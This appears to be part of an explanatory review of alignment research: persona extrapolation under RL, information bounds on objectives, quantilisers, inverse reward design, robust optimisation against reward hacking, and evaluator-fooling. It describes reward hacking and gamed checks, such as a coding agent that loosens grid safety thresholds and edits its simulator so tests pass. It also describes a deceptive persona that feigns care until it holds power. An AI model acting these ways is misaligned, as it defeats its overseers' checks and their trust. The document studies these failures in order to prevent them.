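The difficulty comes when developers use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable than any person. The pre-training text contains many kind people but no real superintelligent AI, so the network has to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude would behave. Such a Claude would also have concepts that no character in the training text had. People who grew more intelligent would also have to extend their values to new concepts, but they would do it through their own way of learning and reflecting. Rewarding a network for solving programming and mathematics problems is a very different process, and Bostock sees no reason for the two to produce the same values. In the discussion, he compared them to a paintball fired at a wall in the dark and an arrow that a friend later shoots at the same wall, most likely missing the paint.

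The argument doesn't show how far apart the two processes would end up. Bostock calls the difference fatal because he thinks value is fragile, meaning that a future with slightly wrong values would lose most of what matters. Someone who doubts this could accept the rest of the argument and still expect a tolerable outcome.

Developers could also try to supply the missing precedents. Marks and colleagues recommend writing stories about admirable AI systems and adding them to the training text, especially stories that show traits rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off. These stories could help with a superintelligent AI's general attitude towards people. They would help less with its particular decisions, because the writers would have to know what a good superintelligence would do in situations they don't understand.

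One commenter replied that people have no examples of kind superintelligences to follow either. Choosing embryos for intelligence seems fairly safe but can increase it only so much, and altering adult brains could distort values much as reinforcement learning might. Comparing a specific plan for AI with an unspecified, ideal way of growing up is therefore unfair. This argument weakens the claim that AI personas are *worse* than the alternatives, but as the commenter admits, it doesn't show that they are safe.

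Another view is that the motivations developers strengthened throughout training would mostly persist as a model became superintelligent. The model would not suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and start predicting what a superintelligence would do. On this view, the greater danger is a persona that only appears to care about people and stops pretending once it has enough power. That persona would have been bad all along, and the problem would be to detect it earlier.

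A related reply is that reinforcement learning mostly selects among answers the original persona could have given. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds only about 10 bits of selection, so a safe persona should not change much. But training repeats this selection many times, and each round raises the limit on how much the persona can change in total.

Other commenters thought that models with good character might notice the danger and decline to help build a superintelligence without a plan for aligning it. Bostock answered that Anthropic would retrain a model that refused to work. He expected the drive to write code for the company to be one of the most reliable parts of Claude's character, because training and most customers reward it.

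The most practical reply is to start by building trustworthy AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, rather than aligning a superintelligence directly. Large numbers of them could then work on the harder problem at low cost. The pointer to such a researcher is much easier to specify, because the training text contains plenty of examples of careful and honest researchers. But the AI researchers would still have to solve the problem that Bostock describes, and people would have to be able to tell a real solution from one that is only persuasive.

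## How much must be specified, and what weaker optimisation buys

Barnett argued that language models had made an adequate description of human values easier to get than many people expected. How much such a description must contain depends on how hard an AI will optimise it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a lower limit on this amount for an AI that optimises perfectly, and they think the limit is prohibitively high in practice. They studied *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the AI brought them about. Developers want such objectives because they can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

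One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so the code still passes. The company could forbid either trick once somebody had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

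### A lower bound in bits

In the model, a true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1. A designer sends the AI a message about $r^*$, and the AI builds a proxy $\hat r$ from it. The AI then learns exactly what each policy would lead to and picks the policy with the highest expected $\hat r$.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward from an AI that knows its environment perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might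 rearrange the world to produce images that score highly, so $\bar V$ can be far below $V_0$. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

The theorem uses two more quantities. The *mutual information* $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If a person is equally likely to want either of two things and the proxy settles which, that is one bit. A message of fixed length has to be at least $I(r^*;\hat r)$ bits long. The *attainability* $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ of an outcome $o$ is the probability that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the AI might face. If the AI's expected performance is at least $V^\dagger$, then under conditions discussed below

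$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\max_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the AI maximises the arbitrary objective, and $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The KL divergence is in bits this time.

A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe (worth 1) and the rest are unsafe (worth 0). Sort the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer doesn't know which group that is when writing the objective, and the AI will pick the attainable outcome that the objective ranks highest. The objective therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in most groups. An arbitrary ranking does so in 1% of them. Ranking a safe outcome first in every group takes $\log_2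 100$, or about 6.6 bits, per group. Doing so in half the groups takes about 2.3 bits per group, or 2,300 bits altogether. Marklund and colleagues describe this as a contingency plan, because the objective has to include another safe outcome in case the first is unattainable.

### What the numbers come to

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-objective baseline $\bar V + \sigma/2$ is 0.01, and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. The KL factor is

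$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

so the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. A short novel in plain text takes up about as much. More pessimistic inputs raise the bound, but the baseline has much less effect than attainability:

| Arbitrary-objective baseline | Highest attainability | Bits the objective must carry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
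| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 0.3 MB |
| $10^{-100}$ | 1 in a million | 165 million | 21 MB |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | 0.3 GB |
| $10^{-100}$ | 1 in a billion | 165 billion | 21 GB |

Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger figure for the coding agent, whose objective would need at least millions of terabytes. An outcome in that example is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

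But the KL factor measures how much information it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome, not the length of the record, and it grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. For it to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A baseline that small is conceivable if every possible string of data counts as an outcome, since nearly all such strings are gibberish, but the theorem doesn't establish it. With less extreme inputs, the required information would be small enough to store on a phone.

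### Generalisation and human text

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that people like a future in which the grid runs smoothly would then reveal nothing about the same future with one log entry changed. Any real learner could generalise between such similar futures, so a second theorem groups outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but it now uses the attainability of a cell instead of a single outcome.

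Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps. They say that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so a cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

This is the weakest step in their argument. Someone throwing a dart can be nearly sure of hitting the board without being able to hit any particular point on it. Similarly, an AI may be able to keep the grid running in almost any environment, even though each exact log of a year's operation is extremely improbable. If it could do so 90% of the time, the attainability factor would fall from a million to about 1.1, and the bound from 2.3 million bits to 2.6. This is only a lower bound, so 2.6 bits might not be enough. But the theorem gives little reason for alarm if people value broad, reachable kinds of outcome.

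In the model, the designer's message includes any information about people's wants that shapes the proxy, including the text used to train a reward model. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about 55,000 times the 0.3-megabyte bound. By that bound, the file has room for enough information, although nobody knows how much of it concerns human values. Having enough information is also not sufficient, because a model can contain a great deal about human judgement and still rank one terrible outcome above everything else. If the larger figure of millions of terabytes is right, no reward model of this size can hold enough information to be safe for a perfect optimiser to maximise.

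Human text contains information about the world as well as about values, whereas the theorem assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward implies. In the toy case, a designer who knew which group was attainable would need to put only one safe outcome at the top, which would take 6.6 bits instead of 6,600. People who write about what they want already know a lot about what can happen, so they have less need to cover futures that nobody could bring about.

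### A fixed objective and a perfect maximiser

Two further assumptions are that the AI learns nothing more about what people want once it starts learning about its environment, and that it then optimises perfectly.

The proof covers an AI that interprets its objective intelligently, by replacing $\hat r$ with its best estimate of $r^*$ given $\hat r$. This AI can still do worse than one that knows nothing, even though extra knowledge should never hurt an agent that uses it properly. This happens because the AI ignores some evidence. In the model, ordinary policies tend to lead to fairly good outcomes, so the outcomes they lead to are evidence about which outcomes are good. An AI that used this evidence could always fall back on an ordinary policy, so it would expect to do at least as well as $V_0$.

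Marklund and colleagues accept that specifying everything up front is not the best approach. The designer could give feedback while the AI acts, the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or it could learn what people want from the environment. They leave open when such updating would avert catastrophe. They also point out that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so a deployed AI isn't explicitly maximising anything. They leave to future work the question of whether it might behave as though it were.

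Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns an AI that optimises less. It starts from $P_0$, an even mixture of the policies that look best without any information, and pays a cost for moving away from that mixture:

$$\max_P \;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

As in Gans's example, a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some $\beta$ above zero give the AI an expected true reward above $V_0$. This requires only that policies which looked equally good beforehand are not always equally good.

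The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple $\eta$ of the true reward plus independent noise. Expected true reward is $V_0$ when $\beta$ is zero, and initially rises with $\beta$ at a rate of $\eta$ times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a variance of 0.04, raising $\beta$ to 0.1 gains about 0.0004. So the theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be too small to matter, and the theorem doesn't identify the $\beta$ at which to stop. In Gans's example, a developer could have found the best stopping point only by measuring acceptability directly.

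### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a form of limited optimisation with an explicit bound on the damage. A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), its expected damage is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, because it is at most $1/q$ times as likely to take any given action.

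For example, suppose one in a million of a trader's ordinary decisions would crash the market and cost £1 billion, an expected harm of £1,000 per decision. Suppose also that the AI scores decisions with a proxy that omits this harm. The table gives the average value of the AI's decisions in the earlier example where value and error are both standard normal.

| The AI picks at random from | Average value | Ceiling on expected harm |
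|---|---|---|
| All the trader's decisions | 0 | £1,000 |
| The top 10% | 1.2 | £10,000 |
| The top 1% | 1.9 | £100,000 |
| The top 0.1% | 2.4 | £1 million |

If crashing the market scores highest, an AI that maximises the proxy will do it every time, at a cost of £1 billion. A quantiliser avoids this, but each tenfold increase in permitted harm yields less extra value. It also can't regularly pick plans that are very rare in the base distribution unless $q$ is very small. If one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, an AI needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find such a plan regularly, and the ceiling on harm is then a billion times the human level.

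MIRI adds that a quantiliser is less likely than other unambitious designs to hand its task to a maximiser, if such delegation is rare under the base distribution. But the method depends heavily on that distribution, and it works poorly for repeated decisions. If an AI quantilises at 1% three times in a row, a harmful sequence of three actions can become a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this multiplication, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans.

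Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Write the true reward as $U + I$, where $U$ is the proxy and $I$ is everything the proxy leaves out, and suppose that ordinary behaviour loses at most $k$ from $I$ on average. If $I$ is never positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

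and no other strategy has a better guarantee. A similar result holds if $I$ can be positive but has a known upper limit.

The guarantee disappears when the proxy can also miss benefits of any size. Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 does £1 million of unmeasured harm, and another does £1 million of unmeasured good. Ordinary behaviour loses nothing on average. But if only the harmful action scores in the top 1%, the quantiliser will choose it one time in ten, an expected loss of £100,000. Carey proved that when hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. This matters for general-purpose AI, whose actions could have large unforeseen effects of either kind.

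Carey also ran experiments in three simple environments. In one, the proxy for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained on the proxy leaned and fell over. In a pinball game, the agent learned to trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Quantilisers trained on human demonstrations beat the proxy-maximising agent in all three environments. They did substantially better than simple imitation only with the robot, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two environments, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied. The trained systems only approximated a true quantiliser, which may explain this.

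Best-of-n sampling is similar to quantilisation, and developers can already use it. Choosing the best of 100 sampled answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before. This limit protects against disasters that were extremely rare to begin with, but not against ordinary overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed with this method. Building a quantiliser into a trained agent is harder. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

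### A stated objective as evidence

A designer might instead have the AI optimise fully but take its objective less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the terrain she has in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and drives straight through it because the reward function doesn't penalise this.

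In *inverse reward design*, the robot treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, interpreted in the light of the environments she wrote it for. It assumes that she was more likely to write a function the better the resulting behaviour would have been, by her true standards, in those training environments:

$$P(\hat r \mid r^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^* \text{ of the behaviour } \hat r \text{ produces in training}\,]\big)$$

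The constant $\kappa$ measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over her true reward $r^*$. Training had no lava, so she would have written the same function even if her true reward penalised lava. Her leaving it out is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener takes "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

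To stay out of the lava, the robot must be risk-averse as well as uncertain. Suppose it thinks that crossing lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and that the shortcut saves travel time worth 2 points. On average the shortcut is worth +2, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take it. If the robot instead judges each route by the worst of the three possibilities, the shortcut is worth −8 and it goes around. It would also avoid a newly paved road, for the same reason. In situations its designer's instructions don't cover, the robot gives up good opportunities along with bad ones. Having it ask for help would recover some of the good ones, but it would take somebody's time.

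Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where it did substantially better than taking the reward literally. The robot avoided lava even when it had only raw sensor features and no purpose-built lava detector. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training about which squares were targets, but disagreed about some new squares. The literal robot went to those squares, while the uncertain one went to a target that both sensors indicated. This is a small version of the vault problem. The uncertain robot succeeded because it had both readings and could detect that they disagreed, so the method would not catch a perfect forgery, which would leave the sensors in agreement.

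The method requires knowledge of which environments the designer had in mind, and a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Exact calculation is also infeasible because it requires working out the behaviour that every possible reward function would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, for instance by treating Alice's function as a number of demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also has to assume that approximate Bayesian inference over the true reward is feasible, which is a strong assumption for a world-model as rich as a person's.

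Designers can reduce the uncertainty by writing a reward function for each of several environments, which the AI then combines as separate pieces of evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), this method took designers less work than finding one function that suited every environment, and it led to better performance. The method still doesn't cover environments that nobody thought to include.

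### Robust optimisation over correlated proxies

Instead of inferring the true reward, an AI can prepare for the worst reward that fits what its designers know. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that they know the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and the true reward during the ordinary behaviour of a reference policy $\pi_0$. They then look for the policy with the best performance under the least favourable reward that has this correlation. The worst case has a simple formula:

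$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R] \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]^2}$$

$\hat R$ is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each action in each situation, and it grows very quickly when something rare becomes common. The true reward is on the same scale, so a positive result guarantees an improvement over the reference policy.

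In Gans's example with a good answer, a mediocre answer and a hack, the correlation was 0.88. For the policy at $\beta = 30$, which gives mostly good answers, the formula guarantees a gain of about 0.76 standard deviations. For the policy at $\beta = 300$, which nearly always gives the hack, it predicts a loss of about 2 standard deviations. Both figures match the actual change in acceptability. The formula predicts a loss for the second policy, even though that policy scores higher on the proxy, because the hack has gone from 2% of answers to 94%.

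Liu and colleagues compared their method, Max-Min, with the earlier ORPO, which optimises a single proxy with a $\chi^2$ penalty. They tested both on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management, a tomato-watering game, and RLHF. In the RLHF test, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scores 0 on every measure in the table.

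| | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-Min greatly improved the worst case in four of the five tests. It reduced the true reward by between a quarter and a third in the traffic, tomato and RLHF tests, but in the pandemic test it beat the reference policy, which ORPO did not. Every worst-case figure is still negative, so by the method's own standard, keeping the reference policy would have been safer than deploying any of these policies. The negative figures also show that training fell short of the optimum, which can't be below 0.

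A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did achieve positive worst cases in the traffic and pandemic tests (0.20 and 0.65), but these fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the evaluation used the features of the real objective, such as the political cost of pandemic measures, which the proxy had left out. The guarantee therefore depends on someone having already listed the features that matter. The weights in the worst-case reward also show designers which features a policy is most likely to be exploiting.

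Choosing $\rho$ is also difficult. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the traffic test, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a Max-Min policy with a higher true reward than the reference policy. They chose 0.3 because it had the best worst case, so this rule worked in that test without access to the true reward. They also suggest estimating $\rho$ from a sample of cases in which the true reward is known. That is feasible for traffic, but for human values it requires the judgements that are in doubt. Like a quantiliser, the method discourages anything the reference policy never does, since the true reward for it could be arbitrarily low.

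### Whether an agent has to attack its own evaluator

All these methods limit the damage from an AI that searches for whatever scores well. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a sound design would not contain such a search. In his view, the trouble comes from building one part of a system to propose plans that get high grades from another part. Fooling the grader is one way to get high grades, so designers have to make the grader withstand every possible input, which is probably hopeless.

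People don't usually search for whatever plan their own judgement would rate highest. A mother thinks of a few plans because she loves her child, not because she is looking for the plan that would most strongly convince her that the child is happy. If she suspected that one of them appealed to her only because of a mistake, she would drop it. Similarly, an AI that valued diamonds, rather than favourable evaluations of its plans for diamonds, would regard an error in its evaluator as a way to end up with fewer diamonds. It would avoid searching for plans that trigger such errors, so its evaluator would need to be reliable only for the plans it considers.

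But an agent can fool itself without wanting to. Any agent that compares enough plans and picks the one with the highest estimate selects for overestimates as well as value. In the example with normally distributed value and error, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is worth about 2.3 less than its score, and the highest-scoring of a million about 3.4 less. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score can be almost entirely error. The mother is safe partly because she considers so few plans. Armstrong makes the same point in his argument about siren worlds.

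Turner's agent can foresee this and avoid it by searching less widely or distrusting plans that look too good. But then it resembles a quantiliser whose base distribution is its own habits of thought, and like a quantiliser, it misses good plans that it never considers. It also has to value diamonds in the first place, and developers who train it by grading its plans can't tell from the grades whether it does.
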